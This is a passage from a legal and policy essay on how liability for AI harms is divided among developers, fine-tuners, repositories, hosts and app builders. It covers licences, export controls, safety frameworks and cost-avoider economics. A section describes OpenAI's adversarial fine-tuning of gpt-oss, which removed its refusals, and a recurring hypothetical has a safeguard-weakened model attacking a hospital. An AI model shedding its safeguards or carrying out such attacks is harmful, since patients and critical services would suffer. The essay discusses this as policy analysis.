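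Two other cases suggest that precautions matter a lot. A Guangzhou court held an image-generation service itself liable for infringing the Ultraman copyright, as Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* explains. Mondaq's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable of Copyright Infringement* lists the precautions the service had failed to take. A Shanghai court cleared a platform that had taken some of them, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

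| Court | Precautions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou Internet Court | No complaint channel, warnings to users or clear labels | Service liable; 10,000 yuan |
| Hangzhou courts | Refused in its terms to review uploads; blocked content only after the lawsuit | Platform liable for contributing; 30,000 yuan |
| Shanghai Jinshan District Court | Complaint channel and copyright terms for users | User liable, platform not |

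The Hangzhou platform stored the LoRAs, helped users train them and ran the finished combination. A repository that only stored them would have earned less from each picture and couldn't have inspected the results. The problem is also easier to spot in the copyright cases than in the hospital case, because anyone who looks at the homepage can recognise Ultraman, while nobody can recognise a weakened safeguard by looking at B's files.

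### What repositories remove

Repositories often remove more than the law requires. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) describes how sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai reserve the power to restrict or remove models they consider likely to cause harm. Hugging Face also encourages uploaders to disclose the original model, the training data and the licence. These disclosures would help an investigator trace B's version back to A.

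In May 2025 Civitai, which specialises in image models, banned models and pictures depicting real people. It attributed the ban partly to pressure from payment companies and to new laws. Hugging Face stores a much wider range of models. It eventually blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive forum. But Stokel-Walker found that in July 2026 it was still hosting thousands of models whose safeguards had been removed.

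A site can more easily remove a model because of its label than because of what the model can do. It can search for celebrity names or scan for files that run malicious code when loaded. Security researchers had found about 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025, according to War on the Rocks. To find out whether B's medical fine-tune will attack a hospital, R would have to run and test the model, which takes far more resources than scanning a file.

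Kang and colleagues also interviewed 19 individual creators of image models. Most built on somebody else's model and were unsure how to divide responsibility with its developer. They generally supported rules against explicit harms but said they lacked clear ways to check whether a model was safe. Many relied on their own judgement and feedback from other users. R could therefore help by offering a standard safety test when B uploads a model, instead of only asking B to promise that it is harmless.

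### Running someone else's model

When someone downloads B's version, R learns roughly who took the file and when. H's computers process every request and answer, so H can log, limit or stop use as it happens. On the day of the hospital attack, H could have stopped it within minutes, but R could have done nothing.

People could either download Stable Diffusion or use it on Stability's servers, so the Getty trial allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. On its servers, Stability checked prompts for celebrities' names, changed some of them, and filtered out harmful pictures. A Stability witness confirmed that these filters did not apply to downloaded weights. Before the launch, a Hugging Face engineer had warned that the public might not know the difference, and might blame the protected service for horrible pictures made with the unprotected model because both had the same name.

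Some hosts have much less control than this. A company that rents out bare computers may see only that its chips are busy, and it may have promised not to inspect customers' data. H sees more if it offers a ready-made API to B's model, but an attack on a hospital may still look like legitimate security testing unless D explains what the product is for. Extensive logging also creates a large store of private conversations that somebody could steal.

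The law only partly accounts for a host's greater control. The Digital Services Act protects companies that store what users provide, and an answer that H's computers have just generated doesn't fit that description well. Section 230 also fits poorly, because a company that helps create information, even in part, counts as one of its providers. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini's answers if they infringe copyright. Google both trained Gemini and runs it, so the case may not show whether H is liable for B's model.

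American hosts have no special safety duty. The state frontier laws leave out companies that only host other people's models, and the AI Kill Switch Act remains a bill. The patient would therefore probably have to rely on a negligence claim. Suppose A warns H on Monday that B's version has lost its safeguards, and H keeps running it unchanged until the attack on Friday. H would look quite different from a bystander because it sold the service, knew of a serious danger and had an easy way to reduce it. The claim would be much weaker if nobody had warned H and the requests had looked normal. H's contract with D may shift the cost between them, but it doesn't remove the patient's claim.

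If H were responsible only for what it knew, it would have a reason to learn as little as possible. The Chinese courts partly avoid this by asking what a platform should have known. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that these courts expect more care from providers that profit. A sensible rule would require H to do basic monitoring and respond quickly to warnings, with stricter duties for more capable models. It would be unreasonable to expect H to repeat all of A's tests every time a customer uploads a small fine-tune.

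### Export controls after publication

Governments might also apply export controls to companies that still have some control over a model after its publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosts are an obvious candidate, as are chip suppliers and companies that offer fine-tuning on their own computers.

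Controls on the published files look much less promising. American export rules have long excluded most information that is already public. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not those of open-weight models. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025, before enforcing it. Requiring a licence to publish weights might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

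The order that led Anthropic to switch off two closed models in June 2026 shows how a control on hosted access might work. Khawam explains that the government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, even inside the United States. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. The order was very effective at stopping access, but it also cut off American customers.

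Its legal basis is also open to question. Commerce Department guidance going back to 2009 treated using a provider's computers as a service, not an export. Congress could settle this by giving the department clear authority over remote access.

Such an order would have less effect if the model were open-weight. If the government told H to stop serving B's version to foreigners, those users could download the files from R or find a foreign host. The effect would depend largely on the model's size. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it in memory takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. An eight-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per weight takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop.

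Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The United States can't require their developers to get an American licence before publishing in China. It could put those companies on its Entity List, which restricts what others may export to them, and Uren expected this to happen to some Chinese technology companies in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). That might make it harder for them to buy chips for their next model, but it wouldn't remove copies of earlier models that people have already downloaded. Uren also reports that China was considering its own export restrictions. If China applied these before a model was published, they could do far more than American restrictions imposed afterwards.

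Critics worry that controls will drive customers to these rivals. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the June shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models and made American services look unreliable. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues more generally that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. These objections are strongest when a good substitute is freely available, and weaker for a narrow rule against serving a known group of attackers, since most customers would have no reason to leave.

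The United States could therefore reasonably use export controls to deny large amounts of computing to particular foreign groups that want to run or retrain the biggest models. This could delay them, especially if other countries with major cloud companies adopted similar rules. It would do little about small models or carelessness at home. If H, D and the hospital are all American companies with American staff, the attack on the hospital may not involve an export.

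## How do AI companies divide responsibility among themselves?

No American statute requires H to stop serving B's version when A warns that its safeguards are gone, but A could write such a duty into a contract. Companies already divide much of the work in an AI chain through licences, safety policies, cloud contracts and voluntary codes. The stranger can still sue any of the companies, but these arrangements influence who tests the model, who monitors its users and who bears the cost. Whichever company controls the model at the time tends to do the work, though the cost often falls on the one with the least bargaining power.

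### What the licences require

Meta now releases its models on three sets of terms. It keeps its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). In October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model for programming and agent work. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a new licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model for free. The much smaller Muse Glimmer came out in August under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any use (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026).

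Meta keeps more control over its more capable models. It can also charge the most for these models, so it is hard to tell how much this control is meant to protect the public and how much to protect Meta's revenue.

Other developers make different choices. The table compares five models from 2025, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3:

| Model | Limits on use | What B must do when it shares its version | Claims by third parties |
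|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Long list of forbidden uses | Keep Meta's notice, put "Llama" first in the name, follow the use policy | Users must indemnify Meta |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | List of forbidden uses | Bind its own users to the same list | Google disclaims liability |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Users must obey the law | Keep the licence and mark changed files | OpenAI disclaims liability |
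| R1 (DeepSeek) | None | Keep the licence notice | DeepSeek disclaims liability |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | None | Keep the licence and mark changed files | Alibaba disclaims liability |

Google's terms for Gemma 3 pass duties furthest down the chain, because B must impose the restrictions on H, and H must impose them on D. Google also reserved the right to restrict use remotely, though it has no obvious way to do that with a copy on H's computers. It dropped these terms in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

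If B follows the naming rule in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, anyone who sees B's model knows where it came from, and an investigator doesn't have to work out its origin from the weights. If Moonshot had imposed a similar rule and Cursor had obeyed it, Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi on launch day.

Llama 4's use policy also forbids people from deliberately removing safety measures and requires companies to tell their users about known dangers of their AI systems. Limiting the second rule to known dangers weakens it, because if B never repeats A's safety tests after fine-tuning, it may not know of any danger to disclose.

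All five developers try to avoid paying for accidents, but an indemnity goes further than a disclaimer. With a disclaimer, A tells B and D that they can't sue A if the model fails. With an indemnity like Meta's, a company that uses or distributes the model must also reimburse A if a third party sues A over that use. Suppose a patient wins €1 million from A because of D's product. A could demand the whole sum from D, even if a court would have put most of the blame on A. But if D had only €200,000, A would still lose €800,000. The Future of Life Institute's model legislation would void such an indemnity.

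Apache 2.0 contains a narrower indemnity. If D chooses to give its customers a warranty, D must protect A from claims that arise because of that warranty. This seems fair because D decides what to promise.

A developer can also use a licence to try to keep its model out of a regulator's reach. Meta refused to license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people and companies based in the EU. It cited regulatory uncertainty around the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes EU use can pass the provider's role to the company that brings the model into the EU. But Meta still allowed end users in the EU to use products that contain the models. An American company could therefore build a product on Llama 4 and sell it in the EU, and Meta would probably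 still be the model's provider.

### Enforcing a licence

Suppose company A licenses a model to company B on terms that forbid fraud, and B's customers use the model for fraud anyway. A can end the licence and demand that B delete its copy. If B refuses, A has to sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement, and both claims have weaknesses.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 treats anyone who accesses or uses the model as having agreed. Courts often want better evidence that a person saw the terms and accepted them, and H may have downloaded B's version from R without seeing A's terms. Copyright would bind H without any agreement, but American law protects only works of human authorship, and it is unclear whether a model's weights qualify, since a computer adjusts them automatically.

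A can improve its position by making people accept the terms before they download. Mixpeek, a company that sells data-search tools, notes that Muse Spark Open is gated in this way on Hugging Face. Gating also lets A record who downloaded the weights, but not what they did afterwards. Meta advertises that two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run the model, so some users can run even a model this large without a host.

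The original developer's motives are a bigger obstacle to enforcing a licence than the law is. Meta has a strong financial reason to sue a rival with a billion users that ignores its commercial terms, but suing a hobbyist who strips out the safeguards would cost it more than it could recover. The people whom the modified model might harm have the strongest interest in enforcing the safety terms, but they aren't parties to the licence. Srikumar and colleagues note that normally only the rightsholder or its agent can enforce a licence, and suggest that somebody may have to find a way to fund enforcement. They also worry that restrictive licences will drive developers to models with fewer conditions, which could reduce investment in the safest models.

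H can enforce its own terms much more easily, because it can close an account. It can do this even if A released the model under a permissive licence. For example, NVIDIA offers Muse Glimmer through a trial service under two agreements of its own, although the underlying model has an Apache licence. NVIDIA also tells users that it neither owns nor developed the model. That may discourage a customer from blaming NVIDIA for Meta's work, but it wouldn't be a defence if someone outside those agreements claimed that NVIDIA ran the service carelessly.

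### Which models do safety frameworks cover?

The largest developers have published frameworks that describe how they test for severe risks and when they will hold a model back. These frameworks mainly cover models that the company trained itself. Amazon's framework of February 2025 applies to frontier models that Amazon develops. Amazon also sells access to Claude and distributes Muse Spark Open, but it didn't promise in that framework to test other companies' models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework likewise focus on each company's own models.

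Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, covers "Microsoft's most advanced models", which leaves some doubt about whether it includes models that Microsoft only modifies. Two months later, Microsoft retrained DeepSeek's R1 and published the result as MAI-DS-R1. If responsibility follows control, Microsoft should have been responsible for testing MAI-DS-R1, regardless of who did the pretraining, because Microsoft made that version and decided to release it.

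OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals most directly with models passing from one party to another. Since April 2025, OpenAI has treated publishing weights, or letting customers fine-tune a model, as a change in deployment that can require a new assessment even if the model is unchanged. Meta also applies its framework to open releases. It says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release.

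Seven companies offered Muse Spark Open through their APIs on the day it came out, and Meta's framework binds none of them. The model may therefore get only one thorough assessment, by the company that wants to release it, and a version fine-tuned by another company may get none. Without repeating all of Meta's tests, a host could reasonably promise to read the developer's results before offering a highly capable model, test any compressed version it makes, and ask fine-tuners what they changed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could easily do this, since they already employ people who test frontier models.

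### How dangerous could OpenAI make gpt-oss?

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment has to consider how a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, because the released version is only a starting point.

The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology with specialist material and a web browser, and another for hacking with 264 practice challenges from security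 competitions.

The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, put it roughly level with o3. The hacking version barely improved. OpenAI says the original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and failed mostly because it managed its time and tools badly. In simulated company networks, every model the researchers tested failed unless they gave it hints.

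OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached what the company calls High capability, which in biology means being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and found that on most biology tests at least one of those models already scored about as well. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish.

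OpenAI removed the safeguards with only mild adjustments to the training settings, which is further evidence that developers should expect others to do the same. But a developer who foresees a modification isn't necessarily careless to publish the model. If A runs a serious test and finds that even the worst version would add little danger, that result is good evidence that publishing was reasonable. If the developer of a similarly capable model runs no such test, it will look worse, since a court can point to what OpenAI did.

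The study would help A less in the hospital case. It concerned skilled people who want to cause harm, whereas B accidentally weakened the model's safeguards by training it on medical records. The researchers also tested the model with simple tools, not in a product like D's. They acknowledge that their training sets were small, that better software around the model might have raised its scores, and that they didn't try adding back the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

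I am also wary of the comparison with other open models, which resembles R's argument that B could have uploaded its files elsewhere. If each new model scores 3 points higher than the best existing one on a test of dangerous knowledge, each developer can truthfully say it added little, but after ten releases the best score has risen by 30 points. OpenAI recognises this problem and recommends considering absolute risk as well as the increase from each release.

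Results like these also go out of date quickly. In 2025, an OpenAI model and its open-weight counterpart failed the tests on simulated networks, but less than a year later, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. A developer can't rely on the gpt-oss results to justify releasing a much stronger model.

### Selling a model through another company's cloud

When a lab sells a closed model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the lab's usage policy usually applies, but the company that runs the model does most of the daily supervision. In 2025, Amazon ran Claude on its Bedrock service in accounts that Anthropic couldn't access, so Anthropic didn't see customers' prompts. Amazon checked for abuse automatically, could ask a customer for an explanation, and could suspend a customer that broke Anthropic's policy or Amazon's. Google also runs Claude on its own cloud, where customers accept Anthropic's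 terms as well as Google's.

Microsoft has divided responsibility with model developers in two ways. It ran OpenAI's models on Azure itself and monitored them for abuse, keeping prompts for up to 30 days so that employees could review suspicious ones. Some approved customers could opt out of that storage and review. But when Microsoft began selling Claude through its Foundry service in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic could monitor for misuse itself, while Microsoft handled access and billing. A customer who saw both companies' models in Microsoft's catalogue might not realise that different companies were monitoring them.

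In these examples, the company with control usually does the monitoring. Privacy complicates this, because many businesses choose a cloud service so that the lab can't read their data. The lab may then never see the conversations in which the model's weaknesses appear, even though it knows those weaknesses best.

The same division causes problems for incident reporting. Suppose H sells A's closed frontier model and notices that the model has attacked a hospital. Under California's SB 53, A must report a critical incident once it discovers one, but H has no such duty for A's model. If H suspends the customer without telling A, the state may not find out either. A can prevent this by requiring H to report serious incidents to it within, say, a day. Labs and large cloud companies negotiate their supply agreements privately, and some may already contain such a clause.

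Who pays for legal claims depends more on bargaining power. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of OpenAI's models on Azure, if they use the filters Microsoft requires. Anthropic made a similar promise in January 2024 and extended it to customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon has offered to cover claims over the output of its own models, but leaves customers who use other companies' models to seek protection from those companies.

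These promises partly reflect who controls the risk, because the lab chose the training data and the customer can keep the filters switched on. But labs have always controlled their training data, and they began offering the promises when large business customers were worried about copyright lawsuits and could choose between suppliers. The promises cover only intellectual property claims, so they wouldn't help D if the model injured a patient. For most other claims, standard terms protect the supplier. The customer usually agrees to cover claims that result from its own misuse, and the supplier often limits what it will pay to roughly the past year's fees.

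If D pays H $2,000 a month under such a limit, it can recover at most $24,000 from H. Suppose a court orders D to pay a patient $1 million, and H's carelessness caused half of the harm. D may still have to pay $976,000 itself, unless the law overrides the limit or the patient sues H directly. A large bank could probably negotiate better terms, but a start-up would have to accept these or find another supplier, whose terms would probably be similar.

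### Assigning tasks by role

The Partnership on AI tried to divide the work more deliberately. In April 2024 it held a workshop with GitHub on open models, and Srikumar and colleagues turned the discussion into 15 precautions, each with one or more companies primarily responsible. They use four roles: the model provider (A in the example), the adapter (B), the hosting service (R or H) and the application developer (D).

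The provider has primary responsibility for 12 of the 15 precautions, the application developer for six and the hosting service for five. The adapter has primary responsibility for only one, adding safety measures suited to a particular use, which it shares with the application developer. It has a supporting role in seven others, including safety testing and monitoring. Srikumar and colleagues explained that fine-tuning was still a new business and might need closer attention as it matured. Their division looks out of date now that a company like Cursor can do more of the training than the original developer did. The adapter should have primary responsibility for testing its own version, because the original developer can't test a model it has never seen.

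Some of the provider's tasks also depend on information it may not have. The guidance asks A to monitor misuse after release, but notes that A may have little idea how people use its weights. It expects more of a hosting service that runs models than of one that only offers downloads, which fits how much control each has. It also suggests that repositories could review a model's documentation before accepting it, but warns that this might make R look more like a publisher than a neutral platform. R may hesitate to take this sensible precaution for fear of more legal responsibility.

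The guidance distinguishes recklessness from deliberate misuse, which helps with the hospital case. Better instructions from A might have persuaded B to repeat the safety tests, but they would not stop a fraudster. For deliberate misuse, Srikumar and colleagues also recommend policies outside the AI chain, such as better biosecurity. None of this is binding, and a company that ignores its assigned task faces no penalty.

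The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more force because it helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. The Code applies to model providers and assigns no tasks to R, H or D unless they are also providers.

Signatories of the Code promise to give companies that build on their models the information they need, normally within 14 days of a request. They also promise to prohibit copyright infringement in their terms of use or, for open-source models, to warn users about it in the documentation. For models with systemic risk, a signatory must use safeguards robust enough for the way it plans to release the model, and must consider fine-tuning attacks among the threats. A therefore can't assume that safety training is sufficient for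 published weights because it holds up behind an API. The Code doesn't forbid A from publishing the weights, but A has to justify the remaining risk.

Signatories must also look for serious incidents involving such models and make it easier for fine-tuners, deployers and users to report them. If a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved. For a death, the limit is ten days. These deadlines are of little use if B and H don't tell A about incidents, and the Code can't require them to do so unless they are providers themselves. A could fill part of this gap by requiring reports in its licence. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 already asks people to report violations and bugs that might lead to them, but as a request rather than a requirement.

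## Which test gives the strongest reasons to prevent harm?

Private contracts tend to leave the cost of an accident with the company that had the least bargaining power, even if it could have done little to prevent the harm. Economists who study liability begin with prevention, and look for a rule that leads companies to take every precaution worth more than it costs and skip the rest.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American law professor Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it for the least money. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies this idea to customers who use AI tools to break securities law. It objects to making the tools' suppliers pay because it doubts that they can prevent this most cheaply. Calabresi's test considers cost as well as control, so A's ability to prevent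 a harm isn't enough to make A responsible if D could have prevented it for a tenth of the money.

The economist Steven Shavell distinguishes how carefully people do something (care) from how much of it they do (activity). Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra driving puts pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would call it negligent, so a negligence rule doesn't discourage it. Under strict liability, the driver pays for any accident and will take the long route only if the view is worth the added risk. For A, care includes testing and data filtering, and activity is the number of powerful models it publishes.

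### One precaution each

Suppose H runs a model that A trained, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it causes a $1 billion loss, so the expected loss is $10 million. A can spend $2 million on better safeguards to cut the risk by 60 per cent, and H can spend $1 million on monitoring to halve it. These percentages stay the same if both companies take precautions, and each company can afford to pay the whole loss.

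| Who acts | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Spending on precautions | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | $10m | $0 | $10m |
| Only A | 0.4% | $4m | $2m | $6m |
| Only H | 0.5% | $5m | $1m | $6m |
| Both | 0.2% | $2m | $3m | $5m |

Looking for a single cheapest cost avoider doesn't help here, because A and H do equally well acting alone and the best result requires both to act.

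If only H, the company running the model, has to pay, it will spend $1 million to save $5 million. A pays nothing whatever happens, so it does nothing, and the total cost is $6 million. A control test produces this result if a court looks only at who had control on the day of the accident.

If A and H split every loss equally, H still takes its precaution, because its half of the saving is $2.5 million. A's precaution would then reduce the expected loss from $5 million to $2 million, but A won't spend $2 million when its half of that saving is only $1.5 million. The companies could also settle on A acting alone, because H would then only break even by adding its own precaution. Either way, the precaution and the remaining expected loss cost a total of $6 million.

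A benefit test might divide the loss by revenue. If A earns 10 per cent of the revenue, its precaution saves it at most $600,000, so only H acts. If A earns 80 per cent, it acts, and H then has no reason to spend $1 million to save $400,000. The total is again $6 million, and which company takes precautions could change whenever prices do. A developer that gives its weights away might have a share close to zero.

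No fixed division of the loss would make both companies act. A's precaution pays for itself only if A bears more than two thirds of the loss, and H's only if H bears more than half, and those shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

The alternative is to make each company liable for the whole loss if it omits a worthwhile precaution that it controlled. If H has acted, A can spend $2 million on its precaution or face an expected bill of $5 million. If A has acted, H can spend $1 million or face an expected bill of $4 million. Both therefore act, and the total falls to $5 million. Each would still act if it expected the other to be careless, because its precaution costs less than its half of the $10 million bill.

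| Rule | Who acts | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The company running the model pays | H | $6m |
| Equal shares | H, or possibly A | $6m |
| Shares follow revenue, 10% for A | H | $6m |
| Shares follow revenue, 80% for A | A | $6m |
| Whole loss for omitting a worthwhile precaution | Both | $5m |

Equal shares work even worse in a longer chain. If five companies split every loss equally, each will take a precaution only if it prevents more than $5 in losses for every $1 spent. The Future of Life Institute's model bill partly avoids this problem because it doesn't fix the shares in advance.

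Contracts could also give A a reason to take the precaution. If H alone is liable, A's precaution is worth $3 million to H, so H could pay A $2.5 million to take it and both would gain. A cloud company that sells a lab's closed model could include such a payment in its supply agreement with the lab. This is harder with an open-weight model, because H may have no contact with A, and if 20 hosts run the same model, each would prefer that the other 19 pay for the precaution.

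### What the court has to know

The rule that makes both companies act is essentially negligence combined with liability for the whole loss. Its main weakness is that courts must know what care was reasonable. Once H is monitoring, A's safeguards save only $3 million, so a judge who mistakenly thinks they would have cost $4 million will decide they weren't worthwhile. A then escapes liability and has no reason to buy them next time. A judge could also make the opposite mistake and demand a precaution that costs more than it saves.

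Courts must also decide what each company could expect from the others. Suppose A's safeguards do cost $4 million. They are worth buying if H does nothing, since they then save $6 million, but not if H monitors. If A supplies one host under contract, it can find out whether that host monitors. If it publishes weights for anyone to run, it should assume that some people won't. A developer that publishes weights may therefore have to take precautions that would be wasteful for a closed model.

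Causation creates a less obvious difficulty. Suppose A acts and H doesn't, and H's monitoring would have prevented exactly half of the accidents that still happen. A claimant who must show that monitoring would "more likely than not" have prevented a particular accident will narrowly fail, because the probability is only 50%. If H knows this, it can skip monitoring without being held liable, and the total goes back up to $6 million.

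Courts have ways around this. Ramakrishnan points to *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Calabresi, by then a judge, held that a jury may infer causation if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened. Courts have been similarly lenient in asbestos cases and in cases about missing warnings. If they treat AI the same way, H will have to pay damages after all.

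When both companies take reasonable care, there is still a 0.2 per cent chance of the loss, and under a negligence rule the injured people bear it themselves, even if the court is perfectly informed. A legislature could make D compensate them regardless of fault and let D recover the money from any careless company further up the chain. A and H would still have reasons to take precautions, and D would have a reason to choose a safer model.

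### Duties at each point of control

Dries Buytaert, who created the open-source publishing software Drupal, reaches a similar position without using economics. In *Responsibility follows control*, he points out that Drupal's developers are not responsible for a fraudulent website just because it runs on their code. But they control how they handle security flaws, so they keep a reported flaw private until a fix is ready and then tell site owners to upgrade.

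Buytaert would make developers responsible for testing and release, repositories for recording where files came from and keeping them intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if the customer then causes a crash. The bar doesn't control the car, but it could have stopped serving. H is in much the same position if it keeps running a model after a clear warning.

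In the numerical example, these duties produce the $5 million result if somebody enforces both A's and H's. Buytaert accepts that several companies may share responsibility for one incident, but he doesn't explain how to divide the cost among them. Separate duties can also fail to cover dangers that arise only when one company's work is combined with another's, unless the company that combines them has a duty to test the result.

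Buytaert would rarely let a government block a model's release. The government would need clear evidence that release would make mass-casualty or similarly severe harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already make it, and that blocking release would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that level, though he thought one eventually would.

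This is a demanding standard, since a government can reverse a mistaken block but not a mistaken approval. Buytaert answers that blocks do lasting harm too. Rules that only the largest labs can satisfy would protect those labs from competition, and a block may just move the release to another country. These harms are a good reason to insist on his second condition, but a weaker reason to wait for clear evidence of danger, particularly if a few more weeks of testing would show whether the model is dangerous.

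### Should fine-tuners answer for what they change?

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what a model will do, how risky it is and which uses it suits. Zhang proposes basing responsibility on the ability to control capabilities. B would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, be separately responsible for its training data, disclose risks and keep records. Foreseeability would be objective, so B would be responsible for new capabilities it should have expected, even if it did not expect them.

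The objective standard would help the patient in the hospital case, because B should have known that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Hacker and Holweg's consequence scanning would have B look for this danger beforehand, while Zhang's standard would hold B liable for overlooking it.

Zhang's description fits Cursor better than it fits B. Cursor gave Kimi substantial new abilities, whereas B only exposed a hacking ability that A had trained. Making B responsible is still useful, as long as it doesn't excuse A. Suppose B can repeat A's safety tests for $200,000, which would remove a quarter of the risk that remains after A and H have acted and reduce expected losses by $500,000. A's $2 million precaution is still worth taking, because it saves $2.25 million even if B and H also act. If the three companies split losses equally, B would save only about $167,000 by running the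 tests, which is less than they cost, so it would skip them.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, would regulate A first, mainly because so many companies modify models. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. If all of these companies had a developer's duties, regulators would struggle to check them, and start-ups would bear the heaviest costs relative to their size. Some fine-tuners also lack the information or access needed to notice that they have made a model less safe.

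They would therefore require A to consider how others might modify its model, work out which changes would create unacceptable risks, and add safeguards where it can. A might also leave a margin in its safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough), because if the model is only just acceptable when released, almost any improvement by B could make it unacceptable.

But Williams and colleagues accept that this approach has serious gaps. Many of the precautions they would ask of A, such as monitoring what customers do, are impractical once the weights are public. A regulator with power only over A couldn't stop B from releasing a dangerous version. A might also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid A to do. And if A is responsible for every modification, it may ban modifications or watch its customers more closely than they would like.

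They also cite research on techniques such as fine-tuning and giving a model better tools. Most of the techniques improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. These findings are another reason to doubt that the EU's one-third rule will catch the fine-tuners who add the most risk.

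If voluntary guidance and duties on A fail to prevent enough harm, Williams and colleagues would add duties for some fine-tuners. B would have duties if it modified a model that the law already covers and either knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had some other reason to think its changes might create an unacceptable risk. Such a reason could be a warning from A, a large improvement at dangerous tasks, or the use of a lot of computing power. B would have to register and show either that its version was still acceptably safe or that it had dealt with the added risk.

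Under this test, someone who strips out safeguards on a single rented computer would be responsible. B would be responsible for the accidental damage in the hospital case only if it had a reason to suspect it. A could give B that reason by issuing a warning, so A would be tempted to warn about everything and leave the checking to B. Regulators should therefore give much more weight to a specific warning, such as "repeat the hacking tests after any further training", than to a general statement that fine-tuning may affect safety.

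Regulating A first makes sense when A is a large company and B is one of thousands of small ones. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible. Waiting for such evidence before regulating B is harder to defend for the most capable models, because the first clear case might be a disaster.

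### The case for negligence

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explained that American developers already had a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property. They thought liability could fill the gap until Congress or the states regulated frontier AI, but considered it a poor substitute for regulation. Victims might never learn that AI was involved, judgments could take years, and some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. They also noted that courts rarely impose strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control, as A's model has after publication.

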